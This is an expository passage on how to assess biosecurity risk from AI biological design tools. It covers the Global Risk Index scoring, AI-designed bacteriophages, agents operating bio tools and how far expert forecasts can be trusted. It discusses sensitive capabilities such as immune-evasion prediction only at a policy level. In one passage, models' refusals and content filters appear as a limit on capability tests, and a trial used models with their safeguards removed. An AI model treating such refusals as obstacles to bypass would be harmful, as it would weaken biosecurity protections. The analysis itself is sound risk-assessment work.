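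The paper does not discuss misuse, so the assessor asks an immunologist whether the same prediction would help someone cause harm, and whether older programs make it about as well. The immunologist sees only a remote connection to harm, and the assessor scores capability as 1.

Capability needs the most interpretation because developers describe their tools by their intended uses, and an assessor has to work out what else the same function could do. RAND mentions that several of the Red tools enable functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. That prediction can also help vaccine developers choose targets that will stay effective as a virus evolves, so a high rating does not imply that a tool's developers did anything improper.

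Maturity is easier to check, but the assessor has to rate it for the specific capability of concern. Developers may have confirmed one of a program's functions in the laboratory and published only computed results for the others. If the function of concern has only computed results, a high maturity rating for the whole program would be misleading.

Of the three ratings, availability combines several different barriers to using a tool. Shiying. H and ptnhean record separately whether people run the tool on their own computers, through a web service or on a secure server, whether they have to pay, and whether they have to prove who they are. They also distinguish open source, where anyone can read and change the code, from open weights, where anyone can download the trained parameters. Someone who has the code without the parameters may have to train the model again. The July 2025 version of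 their repository lists AlphaFold 3 as running on a secure server, free for users who log in.

To reduce these details to one number, an assessor needs a view about who might misuse the tool. A lone amateur may be unable to afford an expensive commercial program that is sold to anyone, while a well-funded group could obtain it easily. The opposite may be true of a free program with strict identity checks. Two assessors who agree on all the facts could give different ratings because they have different people in mind.

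The rating can also go out of date even if the tool doesn't change. Zakaria cautions against treating technical complexity as a safeguard, since the risk changes when people connect a biological tool to general-purpose AI that can plan and reason, or build it into a system that automates repeated rounds of design. If an AI agent can install and operate a program that used to require a trained specialist, the program has become more available.

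### Step 6: Combine the scores

In the last step, the team combined the ratings into a composite score and used it to decide what to advise for each tool. Zakaria labels the three possible outcomes "recommended action", "consider action" and "no immediate action required". RAND calls tools in the first group Red, meaning high concern, and tools in the second Amber, meaning they need follow-up case by case. The slides don't give the rule for combining the ratings or the cut-off points between the groups, so readers need the full publication for these too.

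The rule can affect the outcome as much as the ratings do. In a hypothetical example, assessors rate two tools only for capability and availability. Tool A is very capable, but its developers don't share it, so it scores 3 for capability and 1 for availability. Tool B scores 2 on both scales.

| Rule | Tool A (3 and 1) | Tool B (2 and 2) | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 4 | 4 | Neither |
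| Multiply the ratings | 3 | 4 | Tool B |
| Rank by capability alone | 3 | 2 | Tool A |
| Use the lower of the two ratings | 1 | 2 | Tool B |

Addition and multiplication disagree because they give different weight to each step up the scale. Multiplying two ratings produces the same order as adding their logarithms:

log(capability × availability) = log(capability) + log(availability).

Raising a rating from 1 to 2 adds about 0.69 to its natural logarithm, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only about 0.41. Tool B therefore gains more from its higher availability than tool A gains from its higher capability. In general, multiplication favours tools with balanced ratings over tools that score very high on one scale and very low on another.

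The numbers are also somewhat arbitrary. A capability rating of 3 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily one and a half times as bad, and the gap between 2 and 3 may not equal the gap between 1 and 2. Suppose the assessors decide that the top level of capability is far more worrying than the others and relabel it 5. Tool A now scores 6 by addition and 5 by multiplication, while tool B still scores 4 by either method. Tool A therefore ranks first under both rules, even though nobody has learned anything new about either tool.

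Whether scores are added or multiplied can change which tools are rated Red. Suppose tool C scores 3 for capability, 3 for maturity and 1 for availability, and tool D scores 3, 2 and 2. Both sums are 7, but the products are 9 for tool C and 12 for tool D. If Red starts at a sum of 7, both tools are Red. If it starts at a product of 12, only tool D is Red, and tool C is excluded because it is unreleased, although it is powerful and well proven.

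The best rule depends on how a government wants to use the list. The simple formula for expected harm given earlier multiplies its terms, so a tool that no attacker can obtain adds nothing to the total, however capable it is. This supports multiplying the scores for a list of today's most urgent problems, although a consistent version would rate a completely unobtainable tool as 0 instead of 1.

Ranking by capability makes more sense for a list of developers to contact before they release anything. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall an open tool or effectively restrict it after release. The developers of tool A could make it available to everyone in an afternoon, after which it would outrank tool B under every rule in the table. A government that had looked only at the products might not notice tool A until it could do little about it.

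*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* uses somewhat different factors to sort capabilities into risk tiers: misuse-relevant capability, accessibility and the potential consequences of the biological function that the capability affects. The tier depends on how these factors interact and on the context. The paper places the ability to run laboratory experiments automatically in the high tier because the risk grows with the system's autonomy, even if no single output is especially sophisticated. None of the Index's three ratings covers consequences separately, so an assessor using them would have to reflect severity in the capability rating, for instance by giving a higher number to tools that could help with a contagious pathogen.

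If one tool scores at least as high as another on every scale, it will rank at least as high whether the assessors add the ratings, multiply them, take the lowest or go by capability. The rules can disagree only when one tool is ahead on one scale and behind on another. Such cases are probably common among advanced biological tools, since the analysis of 57 leading tools mentioned earlier found no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility.

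A team can test how much its results depend on the rule by calculating them under several rules. A tool that is Red under every reasonable rule is a strong candidate for attention. If a tool changes group when the rule changes, the team should explain which rating is responsible. Outsiders can't run this check on the Index because it does not name the tools assessed, as Manlangit and colleagues note.

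### What the Index found

Of the 57 tools, 13 (23%) were rated Red, 15 (26%) Amber and the remaining 29 (51%) "No immediate action required". The last rating reflects priorities at the time of the assessment. A tool could receive it because it can do little harm, because its developers had only computational results, or because few people could get access to it, and the second and third reasons may change.

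The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The report does not name the study in the text, but the figures match the Index, since 61.5% of 13 tools is 8. Zakaria also says that over 60% of the tools in the Red group are open source.

This result matters in practice because a government can't rely on access controls for tools that people have already downloaded. It is weaker evidence that dangerous tools tend to be more open than others. Availability is one of the ratings behind the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. The group is also so small that one tool more or less would change the share by almost 8 percentage points. To show a real link between danger and openness, an analyst would have to compare capability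 ratings with availability ratings before combining them, and the comparison mentioned above found no link.

Manlangit and colleagues report that protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category. This claim deserves some caution because they are a secondary source and the other categories they list differ from the Index's own. Even if the claim is right, it compares counts rather than rates, so protein engineering could have the most Red tools because it supplied many of the 57 tools, without being unusually risky.

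The headline figure of 23% has the same problem on a larger scale, because it describes a group that the team chose for advanced capability and variety, not biological tools in general. If the ratings are correct, at least 13 of the 1,131 tools (1.1%) are Red. The true share depends on how many of the 1,074 tools that the team did not assess in detail are also Red.

Choosing advanced tools probably raised the percentage of Red tools, because more capable tools tend to offer more help for good and bad purposes alike. The effect of choosing for variety is harder to predict. If twenty very similar programs all had a worrying capability, a minimal set might include just one of them, and the Index would list one Red tool instead of twenty. A large family of harmless programs would shrink in the same way. There is no particular reason to expect the whole shortlist of 367 to have the same share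 of Red tools as the 57, but if it did, it would contain about 84, and at least 7% of everything the search found would be Red.

A team that wanted to know how common such tools are could take a random sample of those it had left out. Suppose it assesses 50 of the 1,074 and rates none of them Red. If the true share of Red tools is p, the chance of this happening is approximately

(1 − p)⁵⁰,

which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 5.8%. The team could then be fairly confident that the group it had left out contained no more than about 62 Red tools. At five days per tool, the sample would take 250 working days, nearly as long as assessing the original 57. A government that only wants to find the most worrying tools has better uses for that time.

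## What published papers show about a tool, and what they miss

Developers write most of the papers an assessor reads, and they write them to show that a tool is useful. They might report that a model designed a more stable enzyme or predicted how a mutation changes a protein. The assessor wants to know whether the same model would help someone cause harm. To answer that from the paper, the assessor has to assume that the result is sound, that it would transfer to a harmful task, and that other people could reproduce it.

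### From a benign result to a harmful use

The AI-designed bacterial viruses mentioned earlier, called bacteriophages or phages, are a good case for examining these assumptions. Researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to compose the complete genomes, and 16 out of 285 worked. In September 2025 the researchers posted a preprint (a paper that no journal has yet reviewed) called *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*.

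These phages almost certainly exist. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* by King, Driscoll and colleagues, in August 2026, and several outside scientists praised the work in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. The AI's share of the success is less clear. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage therapy group at Waikato University, pointed out that eight of the 16 working phages had acquired mutations, so natural evolution may have repaired some of the designs. If none of those eight would have worked without their mutations, the success rate falls from 5.6% to 2.8%.

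Scientists who reviewed the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, also objected that the team had not compared its models with simpler ways of varying a known genome, so readers could not tell whether the models did any better. The reviewers declared financial ties to biotechnology companies, including one that uses generative AI. Without that comparison, an assessor cannot estimate uplift. If a simple statistical method would have produced 12 working phages from the same number of designs, the AI would have added only four.

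Even a sound result may not transfer to another task. Several studies cited in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that AlphaFold's predicted structures worked less well than experimental ones for predicting how drugs bind. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes a family of gene therapy vectors for which scientists have unusually good data on which human cells each version enters. AI still can't reliably predict how to redirect these vectors to other cells, so developers use it to propose many variants and then narrow them down through repeated laboratory tests.

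Transfer to a harmful task is more plausible when that task needs the same prediction for the opposite purpose. Drug developers predict toxicity to avoid it, but the National Academies describe a 2022 study in which researchers used a predictive model to generate chemicals it predicted would be toxic. An assessor can ask how closely the two tasks match in their inputs and in the property the output must have. It is harder to say how closely the training data must match. In Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of RAND said that nobody knows whether a model needs data on the particular viruses or could extrapolate from a broader collection.

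The remaining assumption is that people outside the original team could get the same result. The phage model is open-source, and users have already adapted it for other tasks. Marc Güell, a synthetic biologist in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that his laboratory regularly uses the developers' tools. This is good evidence that another expert group can run them, weaker evidence that the group could repeat the phage experiment, and hardly any evidence about what a beginner could do. Papers also tend to leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire at the bench and seldom write down.

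Doubts about each step of an inference compound. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a result is sound, 50% confident that a sound result would transfer, and 60% confident that others could then reproduce it. The assessor should be only 27% confident in the whole inference. Even if the inference holds, the tool may be no better than older software for the harmful task.

### Which way the errors run

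Reporting only successes makes tools look better than they are. If a team tries a model on ten problems and publishes only the three the model solved, readers see a success rate of 100% instead of 30%.

The choice of denominator can have a similar effect even when nobody hides anything. The phage models generated thousands of genomes and the team tested about 300, according to Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist who also commented for the Science Media Centre. The 16 successes are more than 5% of the genomes tested but less than 1% of those generated. Nobody tested the rest, so the share of all the genomes that would have worked is uncertain, but it is probably between those two figures.

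Selective testing and publication can also hide a capability. Developers have little reason to try their tools on harmful tasks, and those who do may not publish what they find. An assessor may therefore overestimate a tool's general performance and underestimate its potential for misuse.

Published papers make the field look less capable than it is because they leave out unpublished and proprietary tools. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a literature review by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, notes that much of the data for training biological models is expensive to produce and privately owned. Peppin and colleagues take this as a reason to expect slow, uneven progress. It is also a reason to be cautious about relying on publications, because a company with a large private dataset could have a better model than any in the literature. An employee might get access to such a model, though an amateur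 probably never would.

For security, the model behind the phages was trained without data on viruses that infect plants or animals. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, told the Science Media Centre that earlier work by the same researchers showed that such exclusions can prevent a model from generating human pathogens. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training may partly restore what developers have filtered out. An assessor could therefore underrate the model by treating the filter as a permanent limit, or overrate it by assuming that anybody could undo the filter.

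Publication delay also makes the field look less advanced than it is. The phage preprint appeared on 17 September 2025 and the journal version on 6 August 2026, so an assessor who accepted only peer-reviewed papers would have learned of the result almost 11 months late. Scientific American described the paper as "already old" by then. Reading preprints avoids much of this delay, but fewer people have checked them, and there is still a delay between an experiment and the first public account of it.

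Assessors can also miss published tools because the registries they might search are incomplete. The evidence for this is modest and comes from a hackathon project by Manlangit and colleagues, who describe it as a "fast, scrappy proof-of-concept". Besides noticing the misfiled and missing protein tools mentioned earlier, they compared two of Epoch AI's databases and found several members of one family of protein design models in the specialised database, but only the original model in the general one. They inferred that broad registries undercount specialised tools.

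One family is weak evidence for that conclusion, and a cut-off date could explain why the tool is missing from Epoch AI's catalogue of recent biological models. Its developers published it in 2022, and the catalogue starts in September 2024. Assessors can find a misfiled tool by searching other categories, but to find a missing one they need another source, such as a specialist's suggestion. In both cases, a careless search gives too low a count, and any tool they overlook gets no rating.

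Most of these errors make the field as a whole look safer than it is, even though individual papers may contain exaggerated claims. They are especially serious when an assessor claims that no tool can do something. Other people can check a claim that a particular tool can do it by reading the paper behind the claim, but the evidence for the negative claim is the absence of such a paper, which could have several other causes.

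### "No immediate risk" and 13 Red tools

Two assessments of the literature reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues found that current biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk". Nine months later, the Global Risk Index rated 13 such tools Red.

The two conclusions could both be right, because the teams asked different questions. Peppin and colleagues asked whether anyone had shown that AI increases biological risk. They found that biological tools still made unexpected errors at the tasks their developers built them for. Using the tools well took advanced skills, and an attacker would still have to make and test the product. They also knew of no case in which someone had used such a tool to cause harm. The other team built the Index to help governments decide which tools to examine first, and a tool can deserve early examination while adding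 very little to the risk today.

The two also agree about which models need attention. Peppin and colleagues recommend focusing on models built or adapted for biology instead of all general-purpose models. They add that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI will increase biological risk, and want continued assessment of new systems, particularly those trained on biological data.

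Peppin and colleagues and the Index differ on what to do while evidence is missing. Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who claim that AI increases the risk. Before governments require particular tests, they want studies that cover every step from idea to release and compare AI with existing tools. The Index can rate a tool Red before anyone has measured uplift. Peppin's standard is likely to give false reassurance if dangerous tools arrive faster than good studies of them, while the Index's is likely to give false alarms if most worrying capabilities turn out to make little practical difference.

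The two teams' evidence also differed in age. The studies that Peppin and colleagues cite on AlphaFold's weaknesses date from 2023, before the release of AlphaFold 3. They adapted their table of the skills and equipment needed to make pathogens from a 2018 National Academies report. In the caption, they state that AI tools do not overcome these barriers, but a 2018 source can't show what later tools do. Most of the Index's tools were recent, so some may have been too new for the earlier review.

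A controlled experiment could expose a more direct conflict by giving a suitable harmless task to two similar groups of trained people, one using a Red tool and the other using older software. If the group with the Red tool got no further, this would support Peppin's doubts and suggest that the Index had overrated the tool's misuse-relevant capability. If that group got much further, "no immediate risk" would be harder to defend, although someone would still have to show that the extra progress removed a real obstacle for an attacker.

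### The National Academies and the AI-designed phages

A literature-based judgement is easiest to check when it rules something out and someone then tries it. In March 2025, a National Academies committee published an assessment of what biological tools could do. The National Academies describe it as an analysis of technical capabilities, not a formal risk assessment, and acknowledge a lack of empirical studies. The committee concluded that the tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, though any harm would probably stay local. It thought the tools were much more limited at tasks involving a whole virus.

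The phage preprint appeared six months later. Whether it contradicts the committee's conclusion depends on which version one reads. The report's summary and its chapter on design give the conclusion different scopes, and the accompanying news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), words it a third way.

| Source | Claim in March 2025 | Effect of the phage result |
|---|---|---|
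| National Academies, summary | No available tool can design a virus de novo, and no known dataset could train one | Depends on the meaning of "de novo"; weakens the claim about data |
| National Academies, design chapter | Nobody can use current tools to design from scratch and then build a transmissible agent with epidemic or pandemic potential | No contradiction |
| Fuller | No tool can design a "completely new virus" | Depends on how different a virus must be to count as completely new |

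"De novo" means "from scratch", and the chapter explains it in passing as design without an existing example to work from. King and colleagues used a known phage as a template, and their phages are more than 90% similar to existing ones, according to Scientific American. On the committee's definition, then, the phages were not designs from scratch. But someone who had read only the summary would probably not have expected an AI-composed viral genome to work within six months. (The word "novel" in the preprint's title is missing from the journal version.)

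The claim about data has held up less well. The committee reasoned that a model would need data on which sequences produce which traits, not just the sequences themselves. Genome language models learn patterns from DNA sequences without such labels, as Hie (2025) explains in *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design*, an appendix to the report. This was enough to design some working phages when the model had a template to start from. It may still not be enough to predict how easily a virus spreads between people or how ill it makes them, because these traits depend on many interactions between the virus and its host.

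Brian Hie, who wrote the appendix, also co-wrote the phage paper. His survey lists a genome model from the family that the phage team used, so the National Academies already had a published account of the technology, but no one had yet published the experiment. Even a complete and honest literature search has this limit, because a tool may have a capability for months or years before anyone demonstrates it. Some of the phage work was probably under way when the report came out, and someone reading publications could not have known how it was going.

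The study still does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reaches the same conclusion. The phages infect only *E. coli*, and the team worked with a small, well-studied genome. Patrick Cai, a specialist in synthetic genomes, told the Science Media Centre that the next challenge is to extend the approach to much larger and more complex genomes.

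Specialists who accept the same facts still disagree about how worrying those facts are. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University write that people can now compose viral genomes with generative AI but lack the governance to manage this safely. García Ojalvo thinks the risk is lower than with ordinary language models, because someone must test each genome in the laboratory and most fail.

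The committee expected its assessment to go out of date and recommended an "if-then" strategy of reassessing the risk when specified developments occur. One such development is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself. It is debatable whether the phage result qualifies. Only 5.6% of the designs worked, but if each new design independently had the same chance, a batch of 50 would have about a 94% chance of containing at least one working phage. A trigger that specified a success rate and a type of virus would be easier to apply.

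Old conclusions can also keep circulating after the evidence changes. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a blog post dated February 2026, repeats the claim that no available tool can design a novel working virus from scratch and does not mention the phages. It calls the National Academies report new, so the text may have been written earlier than its date suggests. An assessor who sorted search results by date could easily mistake it for a recent reassessment.

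### When an agent combines several tools

A paper usually describes one tool, but scientists often use several together. Hie explains that designers commonly have a generative model propose candidates and a predictive model score them, so the laboratory only has to test the highest-scoring ones.

An invented example shows how much combining tools can help. A generative model proposes 1,000 enzymes, of which 10 would work. A separate predictive model approves 8 of those 10, but also 50 of the 990 that would fail. The laboratory then tests the 58 approved enzymes and finds that 8 work, or about one in seven, compared with one in a hundred without the predictive model. An assessor who read about the tools separately could miss this improvement, because most of the generator's designs fail and the predictor doesn't design enzymes.

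Until recently, someone had to understand both tools to combine them. AI agents could reduce the need for this expertise. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested the early steps of this process with agents based on seven language models. Many of the models scored around 80% on questions about which tool performs a given function. All of them did worse when the questions described a realistic biological project and the models had to work out which function it required.

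The RAND team also ran two case studies, one with a tool that predicts immune evasion and the other with a protein design model. The agents had to navigate each tool's code, identify the information they needed and perform simple operations. They could use both tools, but most did not succeed every time, often because they mishandled data. Their reliability also depended on the protein involved. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict which instructions would work.

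These results may understate what some of the models can do. Models with private parameters often refused a request, or a content filter blocked it, particularly when the task involved viral proteins. A refusal is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. On the other hand, the tasks were deliberately simple, and each case study involved a single biological tool. Lee and colleagues therefore provide evidence that agents can operate such tools, but not that they can combine several into a successful project.

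Errors accumulate quickly in longer projects. An agent that completes each step correctly 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of completing five steps in a row. If it detects every mistake and can retry each failed step once, its chance per step rises to 96% and its chance of completing all five to 82%. Better error checking in a general-purpose model could therefore make a whole set of biological tools easier to use, and an assessor who tracks only papers on those tools would miss the change.

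In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned about testing agents and tools separately, and reading about them separately has the same weakness. The Forum also said that agents might be able to use published papers, documentation and open-source software to approximate tools whose developers restrict access. If so, a low availability rating would be less reassuring for a tool that its developers had described in detail. The Forum calls these concerns preliminary. It based them on conversations with experts, including some at its member companies, and did not measure how much a combination of tools adds.

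Assessors cannot read about every combination, because the Index's 57 tools form 1,596 pairs, not counting larger groups. They could instead review pairs of different categories, since the Index's eight categories form only 28. For each pair, they could look for papers in which scientists used tools from both categories together, and then ask how much of that work an agent can now do.

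## How far expert judgement can be relied on

Someone in the field usually knows what a published paper leaves out. A biologist may have heard that a tool fails outside its developers' laboratory, or may use a better one that its makers never advertised. Assessors can consult such people to find tools that the literature search missed, to interpret what a result means for misuse, and to estimate the likelihood of events such as a successful attack. An expert who is good at one of these tasks may be poor at the others.

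### Finding tools

Experts are most reliable at finding tools, because an assessor can check their answers. If an immunologist names a program, the assessor can look it up the same day, and a useless suggestion wastes only a few minutes. Experts apparently supplied about one in six of the tools in the Global Risk Index search, according to Zakaria's provisional figures.

It is harder to know how many tools the experts missed as well. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and their method works here too. Suppose one expert lists 40 tools and a second, working separately, lists 30, and 12 tools appear on both lists. The second expert has named 30% of the first expert's tools. If that expert also knows 30% of all the tools that exist, the total is

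40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 58 different tools, so about 42 are still missing. But the calculation assumes that the two experts learn about tools independently. If they read the same journals and attend the same conferences, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With 20 tools on both lists, the estimated total would have been 60, and the assessors, having found 50, would have thought they were nearly finished. It therefore helps to ask experts from different countries and specialities.

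### Interpreting results

Judging what a result means for misuse requires understanding both the tool and the project an attacker would be trying to complete, and few people know both well. A protein designer can tell whether a reported improvement is large but may never have thought about weapons, and a specialist in terrorism may not be able to tell an important paper from a routine one.

International Security's policy brief *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* reports that US intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited, ad hoc relationships with science advisers. It also criticises many assessments, by intelligence agencies and by outsiders, for concentrating on narrow technical details and neglecting the broader social and scientific factors that affect terrorist threats. An assessment that consulted only people who build tools would probably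 have the same flaw.

American bioterrorism experts also characterise biological threats differently depending on where they work and on their own views, according to the summary of a National Academies workshop. Counterterrorism agencies, for example, think mainly of non-state actors. Giving all the experts the same threat model prevents disagreements that arise only because they have different attackers in mind.

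A shared framework can also help, because each group of experts can answer the part it knows about. In 2016 the US Department of Defense and other agencies asked the National Academies for a way to identify and rank concerns about synthetic biology. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, the resulting framework had four factors, including the usability of the technology, and the committee meant it for intelligence and public health specialists as well as biologists.

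Some disagreements remain even when experts share the same facts and threat model. Many experts believe that tacit knowledge protects against misuse because an AI system can't easily pass it on. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments relying on this belief create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

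The case is good evidence that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed at difficult chemistry. It is weaker evidence of how often amateurs succeed, because failed attempts rarely become case studies. It may also not apply to work with living material, which may need different skills. An assessor who consults people on only one side of this dispute will get a confident answer that half the field would reject.

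### When the experts have a stake

Assessors consult experts for their knowledge, and stakeholders because the decision affects them, even if they have no special knowledge. For instance, a hospital researcher who depends on a free tool can explain what they would lose if it were restricted. That information is relevant to the decision but not to how dangerous the tool is.

Consultations often combine the two roles. The workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists report brought together technical experts, companies, officials and congressional offices. For *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, NTI interviewed more than 20 experts in AI, biosecurity, policy and tool development, then asked technical experts for feedback on its recommendations. This is a sensible way to find out which safeguards developers could build, but it would be less suited to deciding which developers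 need them.

Developers are the clearest case of experts who also have a stake in the assessment. They know which experiments failed and how much work the published result took. They may also face restrictions, delays or bad publicity if assessors rate their tool as high-risk. Their incentives conflict, since a developer who wants citations or investment has reason to exaggerate what a tool can do while playing down how someone could misuse it.

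Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts before it released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. A developer is well placed to do this because it can describe an unreleased model to specialists while there is still time to change the release, whereas a government that waits for the paper is too late. But the developer usually also chooses the experts, writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Readers cannot tell from the number of experts how many had doubts, or whether the developer changed anything in response.

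An outside assessor could get more from a developer's consultation by asking for the questions put to the experts, the experts' affiliations and any dissenting views. The assessor could also ask developers mainly about facts others can check, such as what they tested and what went wrong, and have people with no connection to the tool rate it.

Other experts also have interests. A biosecurity organisation may find it easier to raise money when people are worried about biological threats, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, funded the Federation's workshop. Funding of this kind is a reason to ask all participants to declare their interests and to avoid a panel whose members all gain from the same answer, but it does not make a conclusion wrong.

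### Two RAND methods for dividing up the judgement

"How dangerous is this technology?" is a poor question for experts because it combines several judgements, and when experts disagree, it is unclear which judgement caused the disagreement. Two methods from RAND split the question into smaller ones. Each either uses expert elicitation (a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements) or depends on the kind of judgements it produces.

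In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) wanted to measure how threats change as technologies develop. They started from the series of steps a non-state group would have to complete to create a biological agent. A technology can make a step easier by maturing, so that it works more reliably, or by diffusing, so that more people can get it. They asked experts about the current and near-term maturity of eight technologies and used the answers to estimate the effect on the whole series.

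Comparing experts' ratings over time can change which technology ranks as the greater concern. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, experts rate one technology at 5 both now and in a few years' time, and another at 2 now and 4 later. The first is more mature, but any help it gives an attacker is already available. If the two matter equally for their respective steps, the second will change the threat more, so a government has more reason to watch it. A single rating of current danger would have ranked the first higher.

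Maturity is easier for experts to rate, because a specialist can say what a technology does in a good laboratory and give reasons that others can check. It is harder to judge whether a group without such a laboratory could use the technology, and whether the step it helps with was a serious obstacle in the first place. People who design tests also struggle with these questions about bottlenecks. Del Castello and Willis present their work as a demonstration of a transparent, repeatable method, and recommend that later studies consult a broader variety of experts. Their results are therefore better used as a starting point for discussion than as a settled ranking of the eight technologies.

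In 2026 RAND published a second method, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. It scores possible AI-enabled modifications to certain viral capabilities, considering each modification's impact and how capable an actor would have to be to make it. The Global Risk Index instead rates tools and has no separate rating for consequences.

Suppose, on another invented scale from 1 to 5, a modification has an impact of 4 and requires an actor at level 5, a well-funded state laboratory. A new AI tool then brings the work within reach of a good university laboratory, at level 3. The impact is still 4, so the assessors only have to rescore the required capability, and the change from 5 to 3 is a rough estimate of the tool's uplift. If five other tools help with the same modification, the assessors don't need to rescore its impact for each one.

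Because the scores are separate, different panels can also assign them. Public health specialists can judge the impact of a modification, and people who train laboratory staff or study past weapons programmes can judge who could make it. The second judgement needs particular scrutiny, because in the one recent case where researchers could check similar judgements against an experiment, the people with the most laboratory knowledge were the least accurate.

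### Estimating likelihoods

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, a Delphi study published in *Science*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked bioweapons experts about the threat. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds, in which participants answer anonymously, see how the group answered and can then revise their answers. Boddie and colleagues argued that analysing the security risks of biological research requires first estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how far legitimate research is open to misuse. They called this type of assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

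In a more recent study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

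Nobody can check these figures in a useful amount of time. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the true chance is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so a quiet year would provide almost no evidence about which estimate was better. Researchers can only test the same people on related questions that can be answered sooner.

FRI had a chance to do this in August 2025, when Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, was running a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks, all the necessary materials and minimal instructions to complete three core laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use several language models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, FRI asked 77 people to predict what share of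 each group would complete all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts and results.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
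| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups. Every group expected the language models to help, but the trial found no significant difference.

These percentages fit five successes among 76 people and four among 77, so the trial's estimates are imprecise. With four successes in 77, the true rate for novices with language models could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The trial cannot rule out that the models doubled the success rate, but it makes the overall forecast of 27% look much too high, and the virologists' 40% even more so.

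The virologists may have been wrong mainly about novices rather than about AI. They expected 30% of novices to succeed without language models, more than four times the actual share, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it was to learn. Their median forecasts with and without the models differ by only 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters and 15 for the whole sample. (This comparison is rough, because the difference between two medians isn't quite the same as the median of each person's predicted difference.) In relative terms, the virologists expected the models to raise success by a third, while the superforecasters expected them to double it. A virologist's opinion about whether an AI system adds anything could therefore be more reliable than their opinion about what a beginner can do.

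The ranking of the groups is uncertain. If virologists were no different from the other respondents, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 6.5% of the time in forecasts for the language model group and about 18% of the time in those for the internet-only group. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of cases. Parry and colleagues describe the estimates as noisy and draw no firm conclusion from a single result. The trial also concerned novices with chatbots, and experts might be better at predicting what trained scientists could achieve with a biological tool.

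The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Most novices failed even with the materials in front of them, which suggests that practical skill is a real barrier for the typical amateur. But about nine of them completed all three tasks in eight weeks with little instruction, which could support experts who worry about the most talented amateurs.

Assessors cannot simply reduce every expert estimate of what AI can do, because experts do not always exaggerate. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. In the laboratory, at least in this trial, forecasters expected too much from AI. An estimate of when a tool will reach a certain score may therefore be too late, while an estimate of how much the tool will help someone at the bench may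 well be too high.

The difference also matters for risk estimates that start from a test result, such as GovAI's calculation for a lone attacker. In the earlier FRI study, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold if language models were assumed to gain certain capabilities, including a high score on a test. In the survey about the trial, respondents imagined a repeat in which 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The two groups answered different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is odd that hypothetical capabilities raised the estimate more than a hypothetical fivefold gain in practical success.

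### What structured elicitation can correct

An informal meeting is a bad way to obtain such estimates because the first or most senior person to speak can pull everyone else towards one number. Structured elicitation therefore starts by asking each expert for a private estimate before they hear any others. This preserves disagreement that experts might otherwise be too polite to express, and allows the organisers to see whether the group shares a view or is following an influential member.

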